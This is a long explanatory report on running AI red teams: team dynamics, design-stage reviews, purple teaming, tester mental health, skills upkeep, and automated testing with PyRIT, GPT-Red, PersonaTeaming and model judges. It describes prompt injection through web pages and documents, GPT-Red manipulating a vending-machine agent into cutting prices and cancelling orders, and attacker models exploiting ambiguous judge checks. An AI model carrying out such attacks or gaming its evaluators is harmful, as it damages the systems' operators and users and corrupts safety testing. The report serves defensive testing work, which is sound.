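Not everyone worked this way. An engineer on an AI therapy product said that when a test user showed signs of distress, his team offered to meet the person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team felt responsible because test users were helping it to test the system, and no checklist seems to have required it to act.

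### Attacks that the defenders expect

A red team can also find very little because of how it works. One university researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, which makes them less creative. He called this falling into the developers' "defense trap".

Managers can narrow the search too. The expert who tested the government chatbot said a manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. That assumption is risky because old failures can return when engineers change a system.

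Domain experts also have blind spots. The psychologists who advised the therapy company suggested standard psychological questionnaires. These were fine in a clinic, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from an AI system, and the company had to shorten them. The hospital that puts a nurse on its red team should still watch a few doctors use the assistant, because the nurse may not predict how doctors will read a summary at the end of a long shift.

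### Junior testers and senior engineers

On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. One of the testers said that red teams were usually outnumbered and felt it, and that his boss had warned the team not to be too harsh. On another project, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. It takes some courage for an intern to tell a senior engineer that the design is wrong, especially if the intern may later need a reference from that engineer.

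Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams are consistently small, but their participants' teams ranged from four people to 50. The study doesn't give the size of the blue team for each, so six against seventeen is a striking example rather than a typical ratio. The balance can also shift. The same tester's team began to lead the exercises after it learned to produce good test material faster with ChatGPT.

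The most disturbing work also tended to go to people with little power to refuse it. A female tester at the e-commerce company said that men originally checked most of the AI-generated pornography, but those who were uncomfortable with it moved to other work or left. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, so they gradually gave the work to women and assigned new female testers directly to it. She added that meetings felt more normal when a woman presented the material.

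This account comes mainly from one of the two women in the study, so it can't show how widespread the practice is. A manager elsewhere could check for it by listing who has reviewed the worst material over the past six months. The work can harm people and drive them to leave. It also affects what the team reports, because testers who feel they can't refuse an assignment probably won't feel able to challenge a launch either.

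### Starting at the design stage

Much of the resistance comes from testing too late, and Majumdar and colleagues make the fullest case for starting earlier. They argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge plans and assumptions, and that companies miss the point when they only test something they have already built. They want red teaming at seven stages in a system's life, with a blue team working alongside. For the bank's chatbot, this could mean asking questions like these:

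- **Inception.** Does the bank need a chatbot at all, or would a better help page do? What must the chatbot never be able to do?
- **Design.** Will it have access to every account, or only to the account of the customer who is logged in?
- **Data.** Which customers are missing from the training data, and could an outsider plant false records in it?
- **Development.** Could someone tamper with the outside software that the engineers rely on?
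- **Deployment.** If an update goes wrong, can the bank return to the old version without closing the service?
- **Maintenance.** Would anybody notice if the chatbot's advice slowly got worse?
- **Retirement.** Who deletes the stored conversations, and what else will stop working when the chatbot does?

Most of these questions don't require skill at attacking models. Majumdar and colleagues want managers, lawyers and risk staff to take part, and a lawyer may well be the first to ask about the stored conversations.

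The practical argument for involving the team early is that problems are easier to fix then. Before anyone has written code, the bank can limit the chatbot's access to accounts by changing a line on a diagram. After launch, the same change could mean rebuilding the connection to the database and testing it all again. In the weather case, somebody who asked early on who could switch off the sensors might have exposed the flaw while it was still easy to fix. Ren and colleagues add that testers may seem less disruptive if they raise problems while the design is still changing.

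The Japan AI Safety Institute advises the red team to analyse risks from the planning phase, so that developers have less to redo, but it still expects a full exercise on the system before release. For large systems, it suggests testing individual components at suitable points during development.

Early involvement has limits. Majumdar and colleagues argue for their method without testing it, and they admit that it needs tools that don't yet exist and a lot of coordination, and that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to systems whose behaviour varies by chance. A design review also can't show what a model will do. For example, it seems unlikely that anyone could have predicted from a diagram of GPT-4o that it would sometimes imitate the user's voice.

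A tester who helped choose the design in January may also feel loyal to it and be reluctant to condemn it in September. The bank should therefore hold early reviews in addition to the final test before release, and include in that test at least one person who took no part in the design. Even the booking company could set aside an afternoon for awkward questions before its engineers start to build.

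### Working beside the developers

A tester who can ask an engineer how a filter works may save several days of guessing, and the engineer can watch the attack happen and start on a repair the same afternoon. But testers who spend every day with the developers may start to think like them, as the university researcher warned. Ren and colleagues also point out that defenders who see the categories of attack in advance strengthen the system against those categories specifically. Customers benefit from the repairs, but the test then reveals little about any other attack.

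It's hard to say how large either effect is. The warning about predictable thinking comes from a few interviews, and the study didn't count the failures that close and distant teams found. The case for faster repairs rests mostly on common sense.

A company can get some of both benefits by giving its testers different amounts of information. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes black-box testing, where the tester knows nothing about the inside of the system, from white-box testing, where the tester has the design in advance. Black-box testing is closer to an outside attacker's position, while white-box testing lets the team tailor its attacks to particular defences. The bank could give one tester the full diagrams and another only the customer's login. If the second tester found something the first had missed, the bank could suspect that the diagrams had influenced the first tester's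 thinking.

In purple teaming, testers and engineers deliberately work closely together. For example, a tester might get a bank's chatbot to reveal an account balance, then explain how the attack worked while an engineer changes the access rules. The tester then tries to get round the new rules. They repeat this until the tester has no new attacks to try or they run out of time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft used repeated rounds of breaking and fixing to make its Phi-3 language models safer. Because a repair can create a new weakness, they suggest that purple teaming may do more than a single round of red teaming to make attacks harder. This is plausible, but the comparison is between many rounds and one. Separate teams that exchanged reports every week might do as well, though probably more slowly.

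Purple teaming can also improve relations between the red and blue teams. In a conventional exercise the red team effectively grades the blue team, which often leads to blame and distrust, according to earlier research cited by Ren and colleagues. When both teams share the credit for fixes, a boss has less reason to ask the red team to lose.

In exchange, the organisation gives up surprise. The engineers know when the attacks will come and roughly what they will be, so the exercise can't show whether they would notice a real intruder. The organisation also loses some independence, because after three weeks working beside the engineers, the tester may have adopted their idea of what is good enough. And if they fix a failure without writing it down, management may never learn that it existed.

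A purple team's attack success rate can also be misleading. Suppose the bank's team starts with 200 attacks, of which 60 work. After a month of repairs only four work, so the success rate falls from 30% to 2%. A tester who took no part then writes 200 new attacks of similar difficulty, and 36 of them (18%) succeed. The bank should use the 18% when deciding on release, because the 2% applies to attacks that the engineers had practised against.

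The bank could therefore use purple teaming while it develops the chatbot, then have somebody who hasn't seen the defences test it and report to the head of risk. If it can afford only two weeks of an outsider's time, it should save most of that time for this final test.

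## How does the team keep its people and keep their skills current?

The person running the bank's final test needs attacks that work on the current model, and a two-year-old collection may contain very few. Microsoft's team learned this when GPT-4 made its old tools useless. A team also loses skills when people leave, and some leave because they can't face any more of the material. A manager who wears testers out after spending a year training them has to train replacements.

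### How expertise goes out of date

A model update can block an attack that worked the day before. In Gray Swan's tests, prompt injection succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank that rents its model may get such an update without asking for it, so somebody has to tell the red team whenever the model changes.

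New kinds of input create new failures. In 2024, a tester who read only the transcripts would have missed GPT-4o's imitations of users' voices, because the words were fine. A team that has only tested text may not think to listen to the audio.

Agents have made older security skills valuable again. In their March 2026 account of Google's AI Red Team, Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. Prompt injection has become more dangerous because agents now carry out long business tasks while reading sensitive data, and some can unlock a front door. A tester hired in 2023 for skill at writing adversarial prompts may therefore have to learn about logins and access rights, which the organization's penetration testers have understood for years.

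### A cycle of upkeep

A team can keep its skills current by repeating five steps: gathering news of attacks, deciding which ones could work against its own products, practising those, adding them to a shared playbook, and removing the ones that have stopped working.

Google's team has unusually good sources for the first step. It gets help from Trust and Safety and Google DeepMind, and it learns what real attackers do from the company's threat intelligence teams, which include Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group. But Fabian and Rosenblatt note that real attacks on AI have been rare so far, so even Google has few past breaches to learn from. If a team waited for evidence from real break-ins, it would probably prepare too late, but following up every new paper would leave it no time to test anything.

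Smaller teams have to do more of the reading themselves. One tester in the Chinese study by Ren and colleagues starts his day by looking up new AI technology and possible threats before meeting his colleagues to plan tests. Another said his company recruits particularly aggressive users to work alongside its professional testers. This is an inexpensive way to learn what troublesome customers do, though such people may know little about criminals.

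Google's team decides what is practical by comparing the latest research with the places where Google is adding AI to its products. The hospital could do the same for its AI assistant. If the assistant reads only text, a way to hide commands in sound doesn't threaten it, but a new way to hide them in a scanned letter needs attention this week. The team should write down why it rejected an attack, because Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that a fairly harmless attack today could be devastating tomorrow. For example, getting the bank's chatbot to announce that it has moved $500 does little harm now, but it would be serious if the chatbot could move the money.

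Next, the tester who proposed the attack should try it many times on a test copy of the product, and a colleague should reproduce it from the written notes. If the colleague can't, the tester has a skill that the rest of the team still lacks.

The playbook entry should give the model version, the date, the number of attempts and successes, and the access an attacker would need. Without the version and date, readers can't tell when the entry is too old to trust. Google's team revises its list of attack methods as AI systems, threats and attackers' motives change. It also writes up its results as "attack narratives" for the teams concerned, which is a good way to teach people who wouldn't read a table of success rates.

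When the team retires an attack, people should stop spending time on it, but an automatic test should keep running it. If the team deletes the attack instead, it may learn from a customer that the attack works again. The bank could repeat the whole cycle every month, and again whenever the supplier changes the model or the chatbot gains a new input or ability.

### Which kinds of practice have evidence behind them?

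In a capture-the-flag exercise, players attack a deliberately weak system and prove their success by retrieving hidden text or completing another set task. OWASP offers a sample agent called FinBot for such competitions. Players practise prompt injection and learn to exploit excessive agency and flawed permission rules. OWASP's volunteers also maintain the GenAI Red Team Lab, a collection of code for attacking AI systems in an isolated environment, according to an event notice on Meetup.

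Both let people make mistakes without harming a customer. But OWASP's description of FinBot covers what players practise and includes no evidence that they later find more failures in real products. A public exercise also becomes less useful once solutions circulate, so a team that relies on one should add its own puzzles, preferably versions of failures it has recently found.

Some of the better evidence that beginners learn by practising comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people in South Korea a 20-minute introduction and some optional prompt templates, then had them spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce stereotypes. Most failed at first but improved quickly after their first success, and they judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. The study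 had no comparison group, and the researchers did not check whether participants still had the skill a month later.

The participants said that the templates helped them get a feel for the work, but that examples closer to the harm they were looking for would have helped more. Ren and colleagues cite separate research by Dominique and colleagues in which templates improved the performance of testers without expertise. So there is some evidence that a playbook with worked examples helps, at least for newcomers.

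The case for joint exercises with a traditional red team relies on Google's own account. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that adding new AI attacks to the usual methods of known attackers has been very effective at finding problems and preparing defenders, but they give no figures. Google could probably produce some, because its testers log everything they do and then compare the log with what the blue team detected and missed. A bank that kept these comparisons for a year would at least learn whether its defenders were improving.

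The case for courses and rotations is mostly common sense. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) recommends continuing training for people who review or generate harmful material, partly because a worker in one of the study's workshops objected that training at recruitment wasn't enough, but the study did not test a course. None of these studies tested whether a month with the penetration testers makes a prompt specialist better at attacking agents, though it very likely helps.

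A company could evaluate a course by sending half the team first, having everyone attack the same unfamiliar system, and then sending the rest. With eight testers, only a very large difference between the two halves would be convincing, so several companies would have to pool their results.

### Checking the team's skills against the product roadmap

A skills audit compares what the team can do with what the company is about to build. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to list every AI system they run and rank it by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. This covers the present. For the audit, the team should add the changes that product managers have planned for the next year or so. The bank's version might look like this:

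| Planned change | Skill the tests will need | Who has it now | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: customers can speak to the chatbot | Testing speech, including accents, noise and imitated voices | Nobody | Train one tester, and borrow someone from the fraud department who knows telephone scams |
| Summer: the chatbot reads uploaded payslips | Prompt injection through documents | Two testers | Practise on a test copy |
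| Autumn: the chatbot can move money | Payment permissions and access rights | One penetration tester | Train a second person before the design is final |
| Winter: a Polish version | Fluent Polish, and knowledge of how Polish-speaking customers bank | One contractor | Book the contractor for the planning as well as the tests |

The third column is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to list what they once knew. The bank should count a skill only if the person has used it successfully in the past year, in a real test or a practice exercise. It should also plan training backwards from the test dates. If a tester needs a two-month course and a month of practice, training for a March test has to start in December.

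An audit that lists only attack techniques will miss other gaps. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for remaining narrowly focused on technical vulnerabilities. The bank's table should therefore include a row for someone who can judge advice about debt, even if the roadmap includes no changes to that part of the product.

At least two people should have each skill that the bank can't do without. If one tester in five leaves each year, the bank has a 20% chance of losing a skill within the year when only one person has it. The chance falls to 4% when two people have it, provided that they decide independently whether to leave. Their decisions may not be independent if both have spent the year reading the same violent transcripts.

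### What the work does to testers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries risks beyond those of content moderation. Moderators review users' posts and remove the unacceptable ones, but red-teamers help to create the material they examine. A tester may have to write as a white supremacist would, coax the model into agreeing, record the reply and repeat the process. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and fear that it causes moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after taking part in something they believe is wrong.

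The paper supports the argument with research on other kinds of pretend harm. In one experiment, people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew wasn't real, and still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but measurable, when the learner communicated only in text. This suggests that pretending to cause harm can be stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts. The paper's other comparisons, with slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed, have much less in common with typing to a chatbot.

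In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Workers described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves.

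The harms reported in the survey were milder than those described in the interviews. On average, respondents rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts, and their sleep was between fair and good, though those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse (r = 0.43). Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with the material, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. In later workshops, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognise, but only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the testers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise felt positive about the work.

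Kim and colleagues measured distress and self-esteem in 20 people before and after a session. The participants had studied at universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans look down on, and their task was to get chatbots to insult people like them. The average increase in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. Participants also felt worse about how others saw their group, although their personal self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support.

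Even so, 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time. Several felt both proud of a successful attack and hurt by it, and some were comforted when the model refused to insult them. The study had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the insults from that of 45 minutes of hard, frustrating work. It also measured distress right after the task, so the results don't show whether the distress lasted.

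Assigning testers to harms they know from experience can help a red team, but it may also affect those testers over time. In Google DeepMind's STAR study, members of a group flagged more hate speech against that group than outsiders did, and Kim's participants drew on insults they had heard. But one person Zhang and colleagues interviewed warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have a long-term effect. A team with one Hispanic tester shouldn't send that person every transcript that insults Hispanic people. Other testers could write and run the attacks, and the Hispanic tester could read a sample of the results.

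The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from content moderators. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) cites research on them, along with a lawsuit by a former Facebook moderator who said violent images had caused her post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues interviewed 19 moderators in the United States and compared them with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. The moderators had clearly more severe PTSD symptoms, but only one met the criteria for a current PTSD diagnosis. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the other group did.

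The paper describes that last result as an eightfold difference in risk, which is a lot to conclude from three people. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been unwell. The study is a good reason to monitor red-teamers' health, but it can't be used to predict how many will become ill.

### Do the safeguards work?

The easiest safeguard is to tell people what they will see. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers often get little or no warning before disturbing tasks, and *Locating Risk* (2025) includes red-teamers among the workers at risk of burnout and trauma. Permanent staff may not know much more. In one of Zhang's workshops, a worker described a job advertisement for their own team as "absurdly vague".

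Kim and colleagues warned applicants in the recruitment notice and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They turned away seven people who had symptoms and gave them details of counselling services. An employer would need legal advice before copying the screening, because it involves asking job applicants about their health.

Participants in the Korean study could stop at any time on full pay, and one asked to finish ten minutes early. For employees, this right depends on how managers measure their work, because a tester may well carry on if stopping means missing a target. Zhang's interviewees felt pressure to work long hours because employers counted the time they worked or the volume they reviewed.

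Shorter exposure probably helps. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing content every day had more psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours per day, but few of their moderators spent more than about four hours a day on such content, perhaps because employers had already set limits. Cutting exposure from eight hours to three may therefore matter much more than cutting it from three to two.

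Rotation is one way to limit exposure. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments, an idea they borrow from social work, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest moving people to other work for weeks or months at a time. The rota has to apply to everybody. When men at the Chinese e-commerce company moved off AI-generated pornography because it made them uncomfortable, women ended up doing the work.

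The results for counselling are mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma, but no less general distress. The comparison may underestimate the benefit, since people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. About 61% of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. The worry may not have caused their distress, but a company can reduce the worry cheaply by using an outside counsellor who does not report to managers.

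Red-teamers may not use counselling even when they have it. Everyone in Zhang's survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough, and another said the sessions were "not for vendors". Most of the companies in Ren's study offered no formal psychological support. One tester in that study said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health.

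Many workers would rather talk to each other. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and they propose paying current and former content moderators to give red-teamers peer support. They add that non-disclosure agreements may cover the attack but not how the tester felt about it, so testers from different companies could perhaps meet as well. It would be wise to check the agreement first. Informal support can also burden the people who provide it. A tester in Ren's study felt that he was adding to his colleagues' suffering, and one of Zhang's interviewees said that venting to family at home was like second-hand smoke.

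Some proposals come from the theatre. Actors "de-role" after a performance by using a routine to separate themselves from the character, and they talk about how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a tester could use a separate computer profile for attacks, think of the attacker as another person, and discuss the session with colleagues afterwards. They didn't test these ideas. Kim and colleagues gave their participants a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but took the last measurement of distress before both, so the results can't show whether either helped.

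The longest trial of a safeguard followed 311 content moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, through a resilience programme. The moderators attended sessions during paid time and practised skills such as calming themselves and managing their thoughts. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) report that secondary trauma did not rise significantly over roughly a year, while burnout and resilience got slightly worse. The researchers work for TaskUs. They had no control group, so nobody knows how the moderators would have fared without the programme.

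The people who stayed in the study may also have been the healthier ones. Only 131 of the 311 completed the third survey. Their average burnout score at the start was 16.9, while the published averages imply about 18.0 for the other 180. Some of the 180 had not worked there long enough to take the third survey, but others may have left because they were exhausted.

On this evidence, a manager should begin with clear warnings, limits on daily exposure, confidential counselling and paid time for colleagues to talk to one another. None of these measures has been tested in a controlled trial with red-teamers, but they cost little and are unlikely to do harm. Automation can spare people some of the work, although *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that it should support testers rather than replace them.

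### Why people leave, and how hard they are to replace

People have reasons to leave besides distress. Many of the workers in Zhang's study saw their job as an entry-level post and expected to move into design, project management or software. One said that the only way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave: "There's no promotion. There's no career pathway." A red-teamer complained that people notice the work only when something goes wrong.

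Zhang and colleagues recommend proper career paths, time each month for professional development, and regular news of what the team's work has achieved. For a red team, the news could be a short note whenever engineers fix a failure, naming the tester who found it. The time for professional development has to be protected from production demands. One workshop participant expected to skip even useful career events because they would count against production hours.

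Contractors have less reason to stay. Pendse and colleagues point out that many work from project to project without health benefits, and suggest a professional body like the American actors' union, which provides health insurance to members who earn or work enough in a year. They also argue that looking after testers is good for business, because persistent stress can make people less creative, so an exhausted team might find fewer failures. This is a plausible hypothesis that a company could test.

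Experienced testers seem to be scarce. The short careers of Ren's interviewees and the EU code's exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator both suggest this. In 2023, a red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the team was "always overbooked", and others were nervous about rising demand. But these sources don't count vacancies or qualified candidates, so they can't show how large the shortage is or whether it has grown since.

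A company should record how long each post on its red team stays empty, how many people leave within two years, and what those people worked on in their last six months. If most of them came from the same assignment, the company should change the assignment before raising the salary.

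## How much of the work can be automated?

A company that can't find enough testers can already automate most of some red-teaming tasks, but very little of others.

| Task | What software and AI agents do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Suggest types of attacker, and pick the next target from a list | Write the list, and decide which harms matter most |
| Writing attacks | Write and revise attacks in pursuit of a stated goal | Set the goal, supply professional or local knowledge, and think of new kinds of attack |
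| Running attacks | Send, repeat and record them, and rerun them after each change | Build the test copy and set limits |
| Judging outputs | Sort the clear cases | Decide specialised or disputed cases, and check the software's verdicts |
| Explaining causes | Vary an attack to narrow down what makes it work | Work out which part of the system failed, and why |
| Recommending fixes | Turn successful attacks into training examples or automatic tests | Choose between possible repairs and weigh their side effects |

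### The loop in an automated test

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and lets anyone use it free of charge. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with moving the team from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. At the bank, a test with such a tool might run like this:

1. A tester writes the objective, which is to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance.
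2. An attacker model writes a message meant to achieve it. The tool can convert the message into another form, such as another language.
3. The tool sends the message to the target, the bank's chatbot, and records the reply.
4. A model judge, which is another AI model, decides whether the reply meets the objective.
5. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the reply and the verdict and writes another message. The loop ends when the judge reports success or the attempts run out.

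The bank can leave this running overnight and have the attacks' success rate by morning. It can also run the tests whenever an engineer changes the chatbot, and hold back the release if too many attacks work. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, Microsoft, 2026) shows engineers how to set this up. PyRIT comes with more than 53 sets of attack prompts and more than 70 converters, but the post describes it as a toolkit that supplies "the building blocks, not the pipeline".

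Microsoft (2025) has also built PyRIT into a more polished product, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which tests both models and agents. Someone still has to choose the objectives, targets and judges, which takes security expertise (see the consultancy Rubinlake's page *PyRIT*). Teams also have to maintain their scripts. When PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July 2026, they had to convert scripts and stored results from earlier versions.

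### GPT-Red

In a basic version of this loop, the attacker is an ordinary model instructed to attack. OpenAI instead trained a model specifically for the job. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing with one another.

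In each round, the defender has an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and the attacker has a goal, such as getting private data out. The attacker can change only what a real outsider might control, such as the text of one web page. It tests drafts on the defender and revises them before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

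In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many different defenders, which pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses. The full run used roughly as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models, so very few organisations could afford to repeat it.

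OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a replica of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Some of this lead comes from practising on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without trying it first, and much better when it could practise. Special training also helped, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both had the same number of practice attempts.

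The comparison covers only part of a red team's job. The organisers chose the scenarios and goals, so the comparison measured how well people and models write attacks, not whether they would have thought of the right risks. The humans were entrants in a public competition, and a professional team with several weeks might have done better. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss.

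GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. People gave it a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

In another test, GPT-Red had ten data-theft tasks to try against a coding agent. It could choose which task to try next and apply what it had learned from earlier attempts. It did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks, but kept succeeding at harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. This is a modest step towards automating the choice of targets, though people still wrote the list of tasks.

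GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek harmful content. It is therefore most thoroughly tested on security failures such as the hijacked email assistant, and these results are a poor guide to how well it would find out what a chatbot says to a grieving customer an hour into a conversation. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep its abilities away from real attackers, and plans to continue using human and outside testers.

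### Automated testers with different identities

One way to broaden an automated tester is to have it write as different people. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built software that takes a known harmful request, invents a persona suited to it and rewrites the request as that persona might put it. Some personas are experts in attacking AI and others are ordinary users.

Across six models, attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time without personas and 22.3% with expert personas that the software invented. Personas of ordinary users, also invented by the software, raised the rate only to 16.0%, although their prompts had the most varied wording. Two ordinary-user personas that the researchers wrote, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, did slightly worse than no persona. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, reported improvements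 of up to 144.1%, but the later averages are a better guide to what a team should expect.

It is less clear whether the personas found different failures. The measure of variety counts repeated words, so two prompts about the same problem can score as varied if they use different vocabulary. The researchers also used GPT-4o both to write the attacks and to judge them, so any blind spot it had could have affected both.

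The personas could also be stereotyped. A practitioner who tried the software said most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. This is a serious weakness if the team wants to find insults that only members of the group would recognise. A model that writes as a nurse may use the right vocabulary, but its prompts won't reflect what nurses learn from working on the hospital's wards, such as which notes the staff tend to leave out.

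In the second part of the study, 11 industry practitioners wrote their own personas and edited the prompts the tool returned. Those who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that a person can add to what the software does by continuing to improve a promising attack. The practitioners broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human testers. Several valued its suggestions mainly for prompting ideas of their own.

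### Where the prompts come from

PersonaTeaming took its starting requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Many automated tests start with a collection like this, and whoever compiled it decided what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, the interview study of 22 practitioners, shows how those decisions pass from one project to the next.

Twelve of the 22 had created attack datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Some reused a dataset because little else was available, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used it. They usually accepted the dataset's definition of harm along with its prompts, but one practitioner removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. Another noticed that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly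 of the same few actions in different words.

Creating a dataset doesn't remove the problem. At least two of the 12 creators drew on older collections. Another creator's team compiled a list of stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. These choices may be sensible, but a company that downloads the dataset two years later probably won't know about them.

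The practitioners also tended to test what was easiest to automate. Nineteen worked only on single messages and replies, and only three on longer conversations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* may not describe company red teams well, since 15 of its participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. But companies can download the same public datasets. The bank could easily run 10,000 attacks from one of these datasets without asking a single question about debt. Someone who knows what goes wrong for indebted customers first has to write objectives that cover debt.

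### Where model judges fail

The earliest judges in PyRIT only looked for particular words. For example, they counted a reply that contained "sorry" as a refusal. Model judges can handle far more, but Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, reports that Microsoft's team saw them flag replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and miss harmful replies that came with disclaimers and polite language.

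A false alarm can waste a reviewer's time and also end an attack too early. In an attack that takes several turns, PyRIT stops as soon as the judge reports success. If the judge is wrong on the second turn, the tester never finds out whether a later one would have worked.

An attacker model may also learn to exploit the judge. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had instructions not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker models commonly used ambiguous cases like this. A team that rewards a model for successful attacks should therefore have a person read some of the successes before relying on the results.

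Automated judges do worst where the answer depends on specialist knowledge. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that machines can't reliably judge instructions for making poison gas, and that professionals have to check their accuracy. Another pointed out that a jailbroken model may produce bomb-making instructions that are fictional or wrong. The hospital has the same problem with drug doses. A judge can confirm that a summary includes a dose, but may miss that the dose is wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

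The practitioner who raised the bomb example also found that a judge could give the same prompt different scores on different occasions, so he used three automated evaluators to reduce the risk. Using three evaluators helps with random errors, but not with gaps in knowledge that all three share.

### Checking a judge against experts

The standard check on an automated judge is to have people grade a set of replies and see how often the judge's grades match theirs. Microsoft's red team and expert contractors spent months collecting and grading several hundred prompts and replies. They graded some only on whether the attack had achieved its objective and rated others for harm, typically from 1 to 5. With those ratings, the team could measure how far the judge's scores were from the human scores on average.

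Song says that the team stores these results separately for each version of a judge. A version includes the underlying model, its instructions, the scoring rules and the setting that controls how random its answers are. A change to any of these could affect the verdicts, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. The software also repeats the evaluation when the team updates the graded examples or the definition of a harm.

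The choice of measure matters because failures are usually rare. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 attacks and 100 succeed. The judge catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 3% of the harmless replies, another 297. It is right about almost 97% of the replies, yet only 23% of the 387 it flagged are real failures. A judge that labeled every reply harmless would have a higher accuracy, 99%. This is why Microsoft also uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged replies that are real failures with the share of real failures that the judge flags. It runs from 0 to 1, and the bank's judge would score about 0.37.

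A reviewer can clear the false alarms by reading all 387 replies the judge flagged. The ten failures the judge missed are much harder to find because they are among the 9,613 replies it passed. A reviewer who reads 200 of those at random has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the bank runs several judges, the reviewer could start with the replies on which the judges disagree.

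A few hundred graded examples may also be too few for a specialised field. If the bank has 300 examples spread evenly over ten subjects, only 30 concern debt. A judge that agrees with the debt counsellor on 27 of them scores 90%, but its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The bank should have the counsellor grade at least 100 debt replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and have a second counsellor grade some of the same replies. If the two counsellors agree only 80% of the time, the bank should clarify its grading rules before trying to improve the judge.

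### Explaining failures and fixing them

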